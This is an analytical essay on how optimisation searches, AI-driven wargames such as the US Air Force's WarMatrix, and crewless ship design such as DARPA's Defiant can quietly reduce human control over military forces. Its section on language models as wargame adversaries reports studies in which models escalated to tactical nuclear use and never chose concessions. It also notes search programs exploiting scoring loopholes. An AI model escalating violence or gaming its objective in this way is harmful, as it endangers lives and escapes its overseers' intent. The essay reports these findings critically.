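Defence analysts use the same basic cycle of changing fleets, testing them and keeping the better ones, but they set out their measures in advance. One example is *Robustness and Adaptability Analysis of Future Military Air Transportation Fleets* (Wesolkowski, Mazurek and colleagues, 2009), by researchers at Canadian and Australian defence research agencies and an Australian university. The paper builds on a Canadian model called Stochastic Fleet Estimation (SaFE). Its data were random, with 100 made-up tasks and ten generic aircraft types, so it demonstrates a method and does not recommend a real fleet.

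The analysts first describe the tasks, each of which requires the air force to move certain amounts of one or two kinds of cargo, such as passengers or freight. Each type of aircraft has a capacity for each kind of cargo, an operating cost, and a list of the tasks it can do.

SaFE then generates scenarios, each covering one simulated year. For every task, it draws a frequency and a duration at random from set ranges. If the frequency is 2.3, the task happens twice that year, with a 30 per cent chance of a third time. Large, rare missions, such as disaster relief, may occur in one simulated year and not the next.

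Another program lists every combination of aircraft that could carry out each task. Choosing one combination per task gives a complete plan for the year, and the aircraft in that plan make up the fleet. There are about 10^101 possible plans, again too many to try them all.

The model scores each plan on two measures, and lower is better for both:

- time = the sum, over all tasks and aircraft types, of days × number of aircraft
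- money = the same sum, with each type's aircraft-days multiplied by its operating cost

One line from the paper's sample mission shows how saving time can conflict with saving money. The air force must move 170 units of one kind of cargo. A type 5 aircraft carries 58 units and takes 12.53 days, so the job needs three of them, or 37.6 aircraft-days. A type 8 carries 132 units and takes 9.45 days, so the job needs two, or 18.9 aircraft-days. But type 8 costs 7.80 a day to operate and type 5 only 2.85, so the job costs about 147 with type 8 and 107 with type 5.

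Neither choice dominates the other. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The options that no other option dominates form the Pareto front, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Moving from one option on the front to another improves one measure and worsens another.

To find the front, Wesolkowski and colleagues used a version of NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm, which makes new solutions by combining and altering old ones. It starts with 500 plans and sorts them into layers. The first layer contains the plans that no other plan dominates, the second contains those dominated only by plans in the first, and so on. To select each parent for a new plan, the algorithm compares two plans and takes the one in the better layer. It mixes the parents' choices task by task and sometimes replaces a choice at random with another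 valid one. It then keeps the best layers and repeats the process, stopping after 100 rounds. Where it has to choose within a layer, it chooses plans that differ more from the rest, so that the front does not shrink to a cluster of near-copies.

### Fleets for more than one future

A fleet that is ideal for one simulated year may fail in the next. Wesolkowski and colleagues therefore ran the search for each of 100 scenarios, producing 45,495 fleets, and compared each fleet with those from every other scenario. If a fleet contained all the aircraft of some fleet found for another scenario, they counted it as able to handle that scenario too. They call a fleet robust to the scenarios it can already handle, and adaptable to those it could handle after a small purchase.

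When the scenarios were alike, about 5,000 fleets could handle more than 90 per cent of them without changes. With extra spending equal to 5 per cent of the fleet's cost, almost all the fleets could. The researchers then multiplied the frequency of the tasks in each scenario by a random number between one and two. The extra 5 per cent now helped much less, and they tested increases of up to 50 per cent. They warn that a measurement of adaptability is only as good as the range of future scenarios used to produce it.

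They also traced how one fleet could grow. There were three useful ways to spend the first extra 1 per cent, which led to 23 possible fleets at 2 per cent. Only four of those could gain any more capability at 3 per cent. A sensible first purchase can therefore lead to a dead end, but planners can see this mild form of lock-in before they spend the money.

People chose the tasks, the costs, the two measures and the range of futures. A decision maker would also set how much extra spending counts as a small purchase. The algorithm chose the combinations of aircraft. Aircrew presumably enter the model only as part of operating costs, so an aircraft that flew the same loads without a pilot would appear in it only as a cheaper aircraft.

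### Three fleets and a missing measure

In a small example with invented numbers, a navy compares three fleets of supply ships by yearly cost and by the number of days they need to deliver a standard load. The first fleet is uncrewed. The second has the same ships with bunks, a bridge and a pool of trained sailors, which add $20 million a year. The third is a mixed fleet of larger, faster ships, half of which can take a crew. The last column, which the model does not yet use, gives the share of ships that sailors could board and take over within a day.

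| Fleet | Yearly cost | Days to deliver | Ships people could take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed | $100 million | 40 | 0% |
| Optionally crewed | $120 million | 40 | 80% |
| Mixed | $130 million | 30 | 50% |

If the program compares fleets only on cost and speed, it discards the optionally crewed fleet, because the uncrewed fleet dominates it by delivering just as fast for less money. The navy's leaders then see two fleets, one cheap and one fast, and never learn of the one that gives people the most control. A genetic algorithm may eliminate such a fleet long before the search ends, because the fleet loses the contests that select parents and leaves few descendants.

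Suppose the planner now adds the last column as a third measure. The optionally crewed fleet returns to the front because neither of the others is as good on control. No fleet drops out, and the uncrewed fleet stays because it is still the cheapest. In general, a new measure can remove a fleet from the front only if another fleet matches it on all the old measures and beats it on the new one.

To exclude the uncrewed fleet, the planner has to make override capacity a constraint. If people must be able to take over at least half the ships, the uncrewed fleet is excluded and the other two remain. If override capacity is only a measure, it ensures that leaders see the option, but they can still choose the fleet that has no override capacity.

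Either way, the new number becomes another rule the search can exploit, as Eurisko did with its crews of 101. If the model counts a ship as open to takeover when it has a bridge and bunks, the cheapest way to score 80 per cent is to install those without training anyone to take over.

### The case for these models

Planners who use such models can fairly say that the model does not choose the fleet. Wesolkowski and colleagues start from the view that a problem with competing goals has no single best solution. A front shows leaders what each extra day of speed costs, so they can debate whether it is worth the money. An experienced planner working without a model also leaves things out, and nobody can inspect that planner's reasoning to find them. With a published model, anyone can read the two formulas and see that neither includes human control. Adding it takes little programming, though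 somebody has to decide how to measure it.

This seems right, but someone still has to cut 45,495 fleets down to a short list that a minister will read. That list should probably include one or two fleets that the model rejected, with the reasons.

### Newer searches

Recent work applies similar methods at other scales. Some programs search for the design of a single ship, and AI now helps run wargames that inform force design, as in the US Air Force's WarMatrix. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) uses a genetic algorithm and a related search to position the platoons of a Swedish battalion against an advancing enemy.

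That is a question of tactics, since the battalion already exists. But the program accepts one to sixteen platoons of various types, so a planner could use it for force design on a small scale by comparing the results for different mixes. With sixteen platoons and fourteen possible locations, there are about 2 × 10^18 placements. For ten platoons, the search needs to test only about 4,500. The program scores each placement by how much fighting strength the two sides lose, and it groups similar placements so that a commander sees a few distinct plans.

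The simulation calculates losses from US Army tables and ignores terrain and weather. Enemy platoons follow routes recorded from a 2003 demonstration regardless of how the battle goes, unless they are destroyed. A search could therefore reward an ambush that works only because the enemy never changes its route.

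## AI in the US Air Force's force-design wargames

The US Air Force wants simulated enemies that react to events, unlike the enemy in the Swedish model, which follows a fixed route. In November 2025 it asked companies how they would build WarMatrix, a wargaming system in which an AI agent would represent "every entity" and respond to events on its own. Four months later the Air Force used an early version in a wargame about its future force, but it has not mentioned such agents in its public accounts of the game.

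*Air Force Leveraging AI for Advanced Wargaming* (Heckmann, 2026) reports a speech by Thomas Lawhead, a senior Air Force strategy official, about the old method of wargaming. Staff spend six months to a year preparing a game. Play can last for weeks, and after each move a group of people decides who won. The game produces a single result, which Lawhead called a "Monte Carlo" of one. A Monte Carlo simulation repeats the same event many times with random variation to show the range of outcomes. Computers were supposed to help long ago, but the big models could not get through four moves in a week. Experts judged the moves instead, and the models were still running after the players had left.

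In its new request, the Air Force asks for simulations that run up to 10,000 times faster than real time, according to wording quoted in Defense News' *US Air Force wants AI to power high-speed wargaming* (2025). At that rate, a simulated day would take less than nine seconds. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI* interprets the figure as 10,000 simulations for every decision, but the quoted wording is about speed. The AI agents would play against each other, against people, or on mixed teams. The Air Force also wants the system to compare cost with risk and to suggest courses of action ranked by risk and resources.

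An Air Force spokesperson promised "human on the loop adjudication", which normally means that people watch the software judge each move and can step in. At full speed, a simulated day lasts nine seconds, which is too fast for anyone to step in. People would instead have to set the rules beforehand and examine the results afterwards.

### The GE 26 wargame

The Air Force first used WarMatrix in GE 26, a two-week wargame that ended on 27 March 2026 in Alexandria, Virginia. More than 150 people took part. According to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability*, they included leaders of Pacific Air Forces, planners from other services and allied countries, senior role players and technical experts. They played more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of war. The game produced "insights" on force design for the Secretary of the Air Force, the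 service's civilian head, and for the Chief of Staff, its top general.

The project's briefing slides, the U.S. Air Force's *WarMatrix* (2026), describe a first version that holds data on 22,000 platforms, such as aircraft and ships. Planners lay out their forces, state their intentions in ordinary language, and find out whether the plan is physically feasible. AFSIM, an existing Air Force combat simulation, then calculates the result of every engagement, and the system logs each event. According to the slides, this version cuts the time needed to develop a wargame or war plan by 70 to 80 per cent. The development efforts they list include AI-generated courses of action and games between users and AI.

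Officials have described the human role in different ways. In January, Lawhead said that software could judge a game "instead of humans doing it". In March, the Air Force said that human judgment remained central to adjudication. Both statements can be true if AFSIM calculates how many missiles hit and people decide what the losses mean for the campaign. The Air Force has not published how often the people in GE 26 rejected a calculated result, which would be a useful measure of their role.

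AI is due to play a larger part. On 30 November 2026 Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's studies and analysis, said that it would use the same AI tools for "blue", the American side, and "red", the enemy. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate", even for blue. He suggested that AI personas of commanders and operators might help, but warned that adversaries may think differently from Americans. That is a problem for any red player built with blue's tools.

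### From a simulated result to a budget line

Suppose the blue team does better in a future game with uncrewed refuelling aircraft than with crewed ones. People will have shaped this result by choosing the scenario, the available aircraft and the measure of success. During the game, the adjudicators can question it. Afterwards, analysts decide whether it is sound enough to show to the Secretary and the Chief of Staff, who can accept it, reject it or ask for another game. Ambler and colleagues also want senior leaders to accept or modify findings earlier, as soon as the first game has defined the problem. They warn that wargames alone are not enough to design a whole force.

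If the leaders like the tanker, it goes to A5/7, a headquarters directorate led by Lieutenant General Christopher Niemi, the service's Chief Modernization Officer. According to his official biography, the U.S. Air Force's *Lieutenant General Christopher J. Niemi*, the directorate develops the force design and prioritises money for modernisation. One office can therefore turn a finding into a plan and argue for its funding. Lawhead described the later stages as building prototypes, flying them, breaking and fixing them, and then buying the product. The Pentagon's cost-assessment office can challenge the spending, and Congress has to vote for it.

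People can still stop the tanker at every stage, but they will find it harder to choose a crewed alternative that the scenario never included.

In written testimony to the Senate, Lieutenant General David Tabor said the reorganised directorate connects force decisions to the budget. He said the Air Force drew up its 2027 budget during the change, and the new arrangement would shape later budgets more directly. GE 26 ended days before the reorganisation began on 1 April, so the 2028 budget is probably the first that WarMatrix could influence much.

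Public accounts mention only "insights", and the Air Force has not publicly tied any purchase, cancellation or new requirement to WarMatrix. GE 26 was partly a test of the software, and the slides present "confident investment" decisions as a future goal. They also list the cost-assessment office's decision on a next-generation wargame as to be determined. WarMatrix may already have changed a classified plan, but outsiders cannot check this.

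### AI-written battle plans

The Air Force has published more numbers about a related task, writing battle plans. It tests software for this in a series of two-week experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

In the second DASH, in the summer of 2025, crews had to match each target with a weapon and something to launch it from. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying that an algorithm produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the human team produced three in 16 minutes. Not all ten would have worked; Claude gave the example of pairing an infrared-guided weapon with a target in cloudy weather. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* reports that the software was about as accurate as people. It also reports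 that two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, which is far more than a crew could read.

In the third DASH, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel developed complete courses of action for problems such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people took around 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their plans were viable. Software produced plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best program's plans were viable.

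The test that produced this large gap did not favour the people. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran it, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately taken the participants beyond their normal training and put them under stress. The participants had about 20 pages of new material to absorb, and forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company behind the best program had reworked every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative documents so that its software could process them. Staff also added the weather by hand. The 97 per cent is the score of only the winner among seven development teams. Ohlund said that none of the industry programs was ready for operations, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

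In May 2026 the Air Force combined programs from the first three experiments. One captain said his team could finish five or six taskings in the time it used to take to finish one, but *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) does not report how many of the plans were viable.

All of this concerns the use of existing forces. A program that can reroute tonight's aircraft may be unable to work out which aircraft the service should own in 2045. But the experiments do show what may happen to the person who makes the final choice. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosts them, told SIGNAL Media that a human would always be the final decision-maker, but also that the number of available decisions was great and growing faster. Someone with 300 options and a few minutes will probably consider only those the software ranks highest.

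### Language models as the enemy

If a language model plays red, its tendencies affect which blue forces look good. Serious research on those tendencies began in 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tested escalated conflicts between invented nations, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than human experts in a US–China game. Both studies tested models that are now long out of date.

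In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They could choose any of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

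Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Full nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule had pushed an already extreme choice to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list of actions, even when it was losing.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold 17 per cent of the time and never won. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in every game and won 75 per cent of them. There were few games, and Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect cannot be fully separated from that of the scenarios. Even so, GPT-5.2 would have seemed passive if it had been tested only in games without a deadline.

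League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected similar results but did not get them at first. Their AI players, representing two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, found ways out of the crisis, even after one state, red, received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suspect that a game's objectives, rather than the models' disposition, cause the escalation, but say they ran each version too few times to tell.

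The largest study measures single answers instead of whole games. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and put each version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Seven of the eight did so most often when advising North Korea. When a model got the same escalation question five times with the options shuffled, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases.

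That last figure is a good reason for a wargame designer to run a game many times. Repetition averages out random variation in a player's choices, but it doesn't correct a consistent bias caused by the player's instructions. If the designer gives red an ambitious goal and a deadline, red may attack early in most of a thousand runs, and a blue force built to shoot first will look like a good purchase. The effect on the choice of force is an inference, since none of these studies asked anyone to choose one.

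### How a game's assumptions can count against human control

Wargames tend to reward the side that acts. League and Dawson say wargames give players a strong bias towards action that is contrary to reality, and Payne's deadlines biased at least one model in the same way. This is some evidence that games favour speed, but the further claim that they favour forces with fewer human checks is only an inference.

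For example, two simulated air-defence forces might be identical except that in one an officer takes two minutes to confirm each target. Over a thousand runs, that force might lose a few more aircraft. The check is there to prevent mistakes such as shooting down an airliner, so if the simulation includes no airliners, the delay has no benefit to offset those losses. If an airliner appears in every hundredth run, the officer has ten chances to prevent such a mistake, but the score will reflect this only if somebody has decided how to weigh the loss of an airliner against the loss of fighters. In a game where every attack is real, the six minutes that officers spent checking the false alarm of 1979 would only lower their score.

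A simulation can also assume that messages always get through. Having sailors on board then adds little to the ability to recall a ship, because the admiral can always do it by radio. The evidence on whether WarMatrix makes this assumption is mixed. The Air Force asked for jamming and cyber effects in its original request, so it knows about the problem. But the slides list the electromagnetic spectrum, which covers radio and jamming, among the efforts in development, and Niewood's remark about the fog of war came eight months after GE 26. The public accounts do not describe how that game treated communications.

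Adding jamming would not necessarily help the crewed design. A planner who sees the radio links fail could put people aboard or buy a more autonomous ship that keeps fighting without orders. If the game gives points only for fighting, the autonomous ship will probably win, unless some runs include a recall, a ceasefire or a change of orders after the link is lost.

The last problem is that GE 26 covered about a week of war, while the forces it was meant to inform will serve for decades. The purchase price of a cockpit or a set of bunks is known on the first day. If a service stops training the people who would use them, the loss of skill may take ten years to appear, and a week-long game cannot show it. Joseph Chretien, a retired US Army officer who designs wargames, sees a milder version of this problem even within a campaign. He observes in *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame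 1,000 Times?* (2026) that some operational wargames make logistics important but fewer make it decisive. GE 26's short span is documented, but the claim that it biases decisions against human control is an inference, and other studies could correct the bias by accounting for lost skills.

### The case for AI-assisted wargames

Defenders of WarMatrix can point out that the old games had all these faults and were harder to check, since nobody can rerun a panel of officers with one opinion changed. The Air Force spokesperson promised "auditable trails" that let people inspect assumptions and outcomes, and the GE 26 software does log events.

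Running a wargame a thousand times also shows how much its result depends on luck, since a lucky shot may decide any single game. Repeated runs can include rare events, such as a stray airliner, that one game would almost certainly miss. AI may also widen the range of plans that people consider. *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (Delaporte, 2026) cites a wargame at the US Army's staff college in November 2025 in which AI increased the number of options and helped novice planners to apply doctrine. Delaporte favours the technology but warns that inexperienced users may come to depend on its recommendations.

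The argument from auditing is the best of these. Running a faulty simulation more times mostly gives a search like Eurisko's more chances to find the loophole, but people can challenge and change an assumption that is written down. Insiders would have to do most of the auditing, because the Air Force wants WarMatrix to work with secret and top-secret data. They would not need new technology. They could take a game in which an uncrewed force did well, cut the force's data links on the third day, announce a ceasefire, and count how many of its aircraft and ships returned. They could start with the data from GE 26, which the Air Force kept for follow-up studies.

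## The USX-1 Defiant, a ship designed with no place for people

The USX-1 Defiant is a 180-foot experimental ship from No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS), a programme run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the US military. DARPA officials ruled out a crew at the start, whereas a wargame can produce results that weigh against crews without anyone intending it. A contractor then used a computer search to explore what a ship without a crew could look like.

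### The rule against people on board

DARPA awarded the first seven contracts in October 2020. DARPA's *The No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) Program kicks off trade space analysis* (2020) describes two competing aims for the programme: to get the most performance from a hull freed from human needs, and to keep the ship running on long voyages with nobody there to fix it. Three companies worked on complete ships, and DARPA suggested they consider hulls that sit low in the water, with less air inside and no "human space". Two others developed ways for a ship to monitor its own condition, which engineers normally do partly by walking round and listening.

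DARPA's requirement that no human would ever be on board at sea applied even during refuelling. Warships usually refuel at sea by sailing alongside a tanker while sailors on the receiving ship handle the lines and the hose. DARPA could have let a few sailors aboard for an hour to do this, but its *No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) Program to Build, Test, Demonstrate First Ship* (2022) explains that the agency kept to the requirement, so the programme needed a way to connect the fuel probe with people only on the tanker.

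This strictness makes some sense because a ship that carries sailors for even an hour needs a way aboard, a safe deck and probably some shelter. One small exception would bring back much of what the rule removed.

### How a search led to the Defiant

Serco, one of the three companies, built a set of software tools called Design Space Exploration (DSX). A design space is the set of all the ships that a chosen list of parameters can describe. DSX produces millions of designs from such a space to meet a range of performance objectives and constraints. Serco used it to create a set of designs for ships of 170 to 270 metric tons, then refined the set into one ship for the preliminary design review and named it Defiant. In August 2022, DARPA chose this design for construction.

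DARPA gave the ship's weight as 210 tons at the time. The finished ship weighs 240 tons without fuel or cargo, so the engineers evidently kept changing the design after the search. DARPA's account does not describe DSX as AI or explain how it ranks designs. DSX is an optimizer whether or not it counts as AI, but outsiders cannot read its scoring formulas, unlike those of the Canadian fleet model.

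DARPA officials decided that the ship would have no place for people, and software found designs that this decision made possible. Serco's engineers turned the results into one design, which DARPA chose for construction. The decision excluded ships with a bridge and bunks, so the search never compared them with the Defiant.

DARPA says it opened up the design space by eliminating all the constraints associated with humans. Dropping the need for headroom, stairs and breathable air does allow hulls that no crewed ship could have, but banning people also rules out every hull that could carry them. If DARPA had dropped the human requirements without imposing the ban, it could have considered both kinds of ship and compared them.

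### If the crew had dropped out on price

Suppose DARPA had done that and asked only for the best performance per dollar. Let P(x) be the performance of a design x, C(x) its cost and b(x) the number of people it can carry.

- NOMARS: find the best design among those with b(x) = 0.
- The alternative: maximise P(x)/C(x) over all designs, whatever b(x) turns out to be.

Both searches might end with the same ship, but in the NOMARS case anyone can point to the sentence that removed the crew and ask the programme manager to defend it. In the alternative, no such sentence exists because the search drops the crew on grounds of cost, as in the earlier example of the twelve uncrewed ships. The official who approves the winning design may never notice that the search has settled whether the ship will have a crew.

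The alternative, however, could show what the navy would give up by keeping a crew. An analyst could compare the best design overall with the best one that carries eight people. The NOMARS search could not provide this comparison because none of its candidates carried anyone. The alternative might even lead to a crewed design if P(x) counted days at sea and a mechanic added enough of them.

DARPA's approach is better for accountability and suits an experiment to test how far crewless design can go. But it is a poor guide to whether a navy should buy such ships, because that decision depends on the comparison DARPA left out.

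### What goes with the crew, and what the ship gains

The Defiant has no berths, galley or life-support systems, according to a company announcement in Seapower's *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026). It also has no passageways for people. In remarks at the christening published by DARPA (2025), programme manager Greg Avicola said the ship was only as wide as it had to be to fit its largest piece of hardware. Because the ship isn't designed to accommodate people, it also needs no ventilation for them, no toilets, and no bridge with a wheel and windows.

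The Defiant also has no engineer aboard to make repairs, or to shut a valve at the smell of hot oil. DARPA relies instead on what it calls graceful degradation. The ship carries enough spare equipment to keep running as parts fail one after another, and after a year at sea it should still meet its full requirements at 15 knots or more. The main components come in modules that a yacht yard can repair.

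DARPA's *NOMARS* lists advantages that the programme intends to demonstrate, including smaller size, lower cost, less drag, better reliability, better survival in heavy seas, and greater resistance to detection and tampering. Most of these are plausible. A narrow hull meets less resistance, and a ship without a crew has nobody aboard to be injured in a storm. Avicola said that the Defiant was designed to operate normally in sea state 5, with waves of roughly 8 to 13 feet. But nobody has built a crewed version with the same range and payload for comparison, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

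Of the gains from the Defiant's design, resistance to tampering most directly reduces people's capacity to override the ship. The Defiant has no wheel for a boarding party to use, even one sent by its own navy.

### Override with and without a radio link

People can still command the ship from elsewhere, as long as their link to it works. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2020) gives the Navy's definitions of two ways to do this. An operator "in the loop" observes or controls the vessel continuously, or nearly so. An operator "on the loop", the arrangement the Air Force promised for its wargames, steps in only occasionally, when prompted by the vessel or by other data.

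DARPA's public accounts of the Defiant do not describe what it does when it loses its communications link. The best guide is the Navy's July 2025 request for designs for a new class, the Modular Attack Surface Craft (MASC), which the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) reprints. Operators would control each vessel from shore or from another ship. The Navy could have asked for a vessel that turned for home if it lost contact, but it listed among its most desired features the ability to "safely continue the mission if communications with the control station are lost".

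The table applies this to a ship like the Defiant, on the assumption that it too would continue its mission.

| Means of override | While the link works | When the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| New orders from a control station | Operators can redirect the ship | The ship carries on with its last orders |
| Recall | Operators can order it home | It comes home early only if someone programmed it to |
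| Restarting machinery | Operators can do some of this remotely | Only the onboard software can do it |
| Steering by hand | Impossible | Impossible |
| Repair at sea by people on board | Impossible | Impossible |
| Repair and reprogramming in port | Possible after the ship returns | Possible only if the ship returns |

An optionally crewed ship differs in the two rows marked "impossible". Sailors who are aboard or can reach the ship can steer it and make some repairs, even if the radio doesn't work.

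A link may also be down because the ship is not allowed to transmit, since a radio signal gives away its position. The Navy wants vessels that can avoid collisions even then. A silent ship may still be able to receive signals, so an admiral could broadcast a recall, but would not know whether the ship had received it until someone saw it turn round.

The Navy's answer is to keep crewed ships in the fleet. Rebecca Gassler, who runs the Navy's buying of robotic systems, and Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, who directs surface warfare on the Navy staff, submitted written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* (Gassler and Trinque, 2026). They stated that crewed ships would assure command and control of uncrewed ones under the most challenging combat conditions.

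A destroyer a few miles away could send the uncrewed ship a short-range signal that is hard to jam from a distance, or sink it as a last resort. But the Navy wants uncrewed ships partly so that it can send them where it would rather not risk a destroyer. People could also refuse to refuel the ship from the tanker, which would stop it eventually, but not in time to keep it out of a strait it will reach in four hours.

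In its 2025 request, the Navy also asks for control stations that let operators run several vessels at once. This saves staff, but if jamming cuts off six ships, one team may have to correct six sets of outdated orders when the jamming ends.

### The sea trials since September 2025

The Defiant reached the Pacific on 4 September 2025. DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo* (2025), an online log of the trials, records that it sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles from Washington State to Port Hueneme, California, in five days. That is an average of about 9 knots. In a week of tests there, the ship reached nearly 20 knots, and its autonomy system took it in and out of harbour and docked it several times. It also completed a refuelling exercise with nobody aboard. The team passed a line across, connected the probe and pumped water in place of fuel.

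The ship then covered another 1,000 nautical miles and returned to Long Beach at the end of September. Engineers spent the winter making changes to improve its reliability, and it went back on the water in February 2026. On 27 March, DARPA reported that the ship was in final acceptance trials for improvements to its navigation and machinery-control software.

These results are good for a first ship of its kind, but they fall well short of what DARPA set out to show. In 2022 it planned a three-month demonstration, but by the log's dates, the second voyage lasted at most about two weeks. The published trials show that the Defiant can cross a thousand miles of ocean unattended, but not yet that it can operate that way for 90 days, let alone the year its designers had in mind. The log also includes no trial in which the team cut the link and then tried to get the ship back.

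Marine Technology News' *Hyliion USX-1 Defiant USV Chosen as Launch Platform for KARNO Core* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Office of Naval Research and DARPA picked the Defiant as a candidate to test an 800-kilowatt power plant of four identical units. The plant should need little maintenance, which matters on a ship with no crew to service it.

On 23 November, Arc announced that it would supply the ship's power-management and electrical systems. Arc, which is still developing the system, says it will recover from faults without human help and let operators start the high-voltage equipment remotely, a job that once required a technician. If the system works, operators will be able to restart a stalled ship from shore as long as they have a working communications link, which can restore a little of their ability to override the ship.

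### Optionally crewed ships and Congress

The Navy's first plan was more cautious. Its proposed Large Unmanned Surface Vessel would have weighed 1,000 to 2,000 tons and carried 16 to 32 missile tubes. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2024) called "optionally or lightly manned" a more accurate description than "unmanned", because a few people might sail aboard while the Navy worked out the technology and how to use it. The Navy tried out its ideas on optionally crewed prototypes. Two of them, Ranger and Mariner, tested the Defiant's refuelling equipment in 2024, before that ship was finished.

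Congress thought the Navy was moving too fast. In 2019 the Senate Armed Services Committee complained that the Navy had a limited understanding of how it would use the large vessels and how reliable they would be, and it worried about the legal status of such ships when armed. That year's final spending agreement paid for further design work only on versions without missile launchers. The next year, the committee wanted the Navy to prove the main engines and generators of certain vessels before buying them, according to Military Times' *The Pentagon wants to forge ahead with robot warships* (2020). In response, the Navy restructured the programme and made land tests of the engines central to it.

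None of these demands required the Navy to keep crew quarters. But when a committee asks how a navy will use an armed, uncrewed ship, it is also asking, in part, how people will control it.

As late as June 2024, the Navy was looking for up to seven medium-sized "unmanned or optionally unmanned" vessels that builders could adapt from existing designs. It ruled out entirely new designs because it wanted the first vessel within a year.

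In July 2025, two months before the Defiant's first ocean voyage, Congress provided $2.1 billion for "purpose-built" medium uncrewed vessels. The Navy's request for the Modular Attack Surface Craft (MASC), released the same month, ranked desired features in three tiers. Room for eight people for up to 14 days was in the bottom tier, along with ease of export.

In August, Captain Matt Lewis, who managed the programme, said that carrying people "creates a lot of other requirements and cost and complications". Captain Garrett Miller, whose group was learning to operate such vessels, said that the Navy definitely wanted them uncrewed. Trevithick (2025) reported both remarks in *Crew Optional Designs Could Be Barred By Law From Navy's Drone Ship*, while Congress was considering whether to require that the vessels be uncrewed.

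Section 130 of the defence act of 18 December 2025 bars the Navy from signing a construction contract for the first batch of MASC until the Secretary of the Navy certifies that the vessels are purpose-built to operate without "human support systems or operational requirements intended for crewed vessels". Section 122 repeals limits that Congress placed on the large and medium vessels in its 2021 act, and instead requires a test in which either the main propulsion system or the electrical system runs for 720 hours (30 days) without maintenance or repair.

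The two sections fit together, since a ship with no mechanic needs machinery that can run without one. But the endurance test can take place on land, and neither section requires anyone to show that people can recall or stop the ship, so the Navy could satisfy both sections without ever trying to do so.

### The price of a berth

The public figures do not show how much crew quarters add to a ship's cost. The Navy's 2025 budget put the first Large Unmanned Surface Vessel at $497.6 million and later ones at about $330 million each. Its newer plan, described in Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy Plans 47 MUSV Drone Ships Through 2031 for Indo-Pacific*, allows $171 million for the first three medium vessels, or $57 million each. Crew quarters explain little of the difference in price, because the large vessel would have been several times heavier and had its own missile launchers.

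Lewis is surely right about the direction, because people need fresh water, fire protection and a way to escape, and each takes up space that has to be built and powered. The Congressional Research Service adds that uncrewed vessels suit missions where a crew might die or fall into enemy hands.

Trevithick points out, however, that a large vessel without even a skeleton crew must be highly reliable and able to steer safely through crowded waters. It is also unclear how to protect it, especially when it operates alone. Sailors aboard could help with all of this, at some risk to themselves.

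A cheaper option between these two is to equip the ship for a boarding team that has to turn it round. The team would need a hatch, a safe place to stand and somewhere to plug in a portable control unit, but not eight bunks and two weeks of food. Both the Navy's bottom-tier wish and the ban in Section 130 concern support for a crew, which requires more space and money. Still, a cautious lawyer might read the ban on "operational requirements intended for crewed vessels" as covering the hatch too.

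### What the Navy is buying now

By April 2026 the Navy had cancelled the MASC competition. Its replacement is what Gassler and Trinque call a marketplace, in which companies offer vessels they have largely developed themselves. Companies whose vessels pass a demonstration at sea can receive production contracts without another competition. The Navy hopes to have the first vessels in fiscal year 2027.

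Because Section 130 names only the first batch of MASC, the cancellation may mean that the ban on crew support no longer applies to anything the Navy is buying. The 30-day test still applies, because Section 122 covers all medium and large uncrewed vessels. The Navy could therefore probably buy an optionally crewed vessel today, although the $2.1 billion is for purpose-built uncrewed vessels and Navy officers have said they don't want people aboard.

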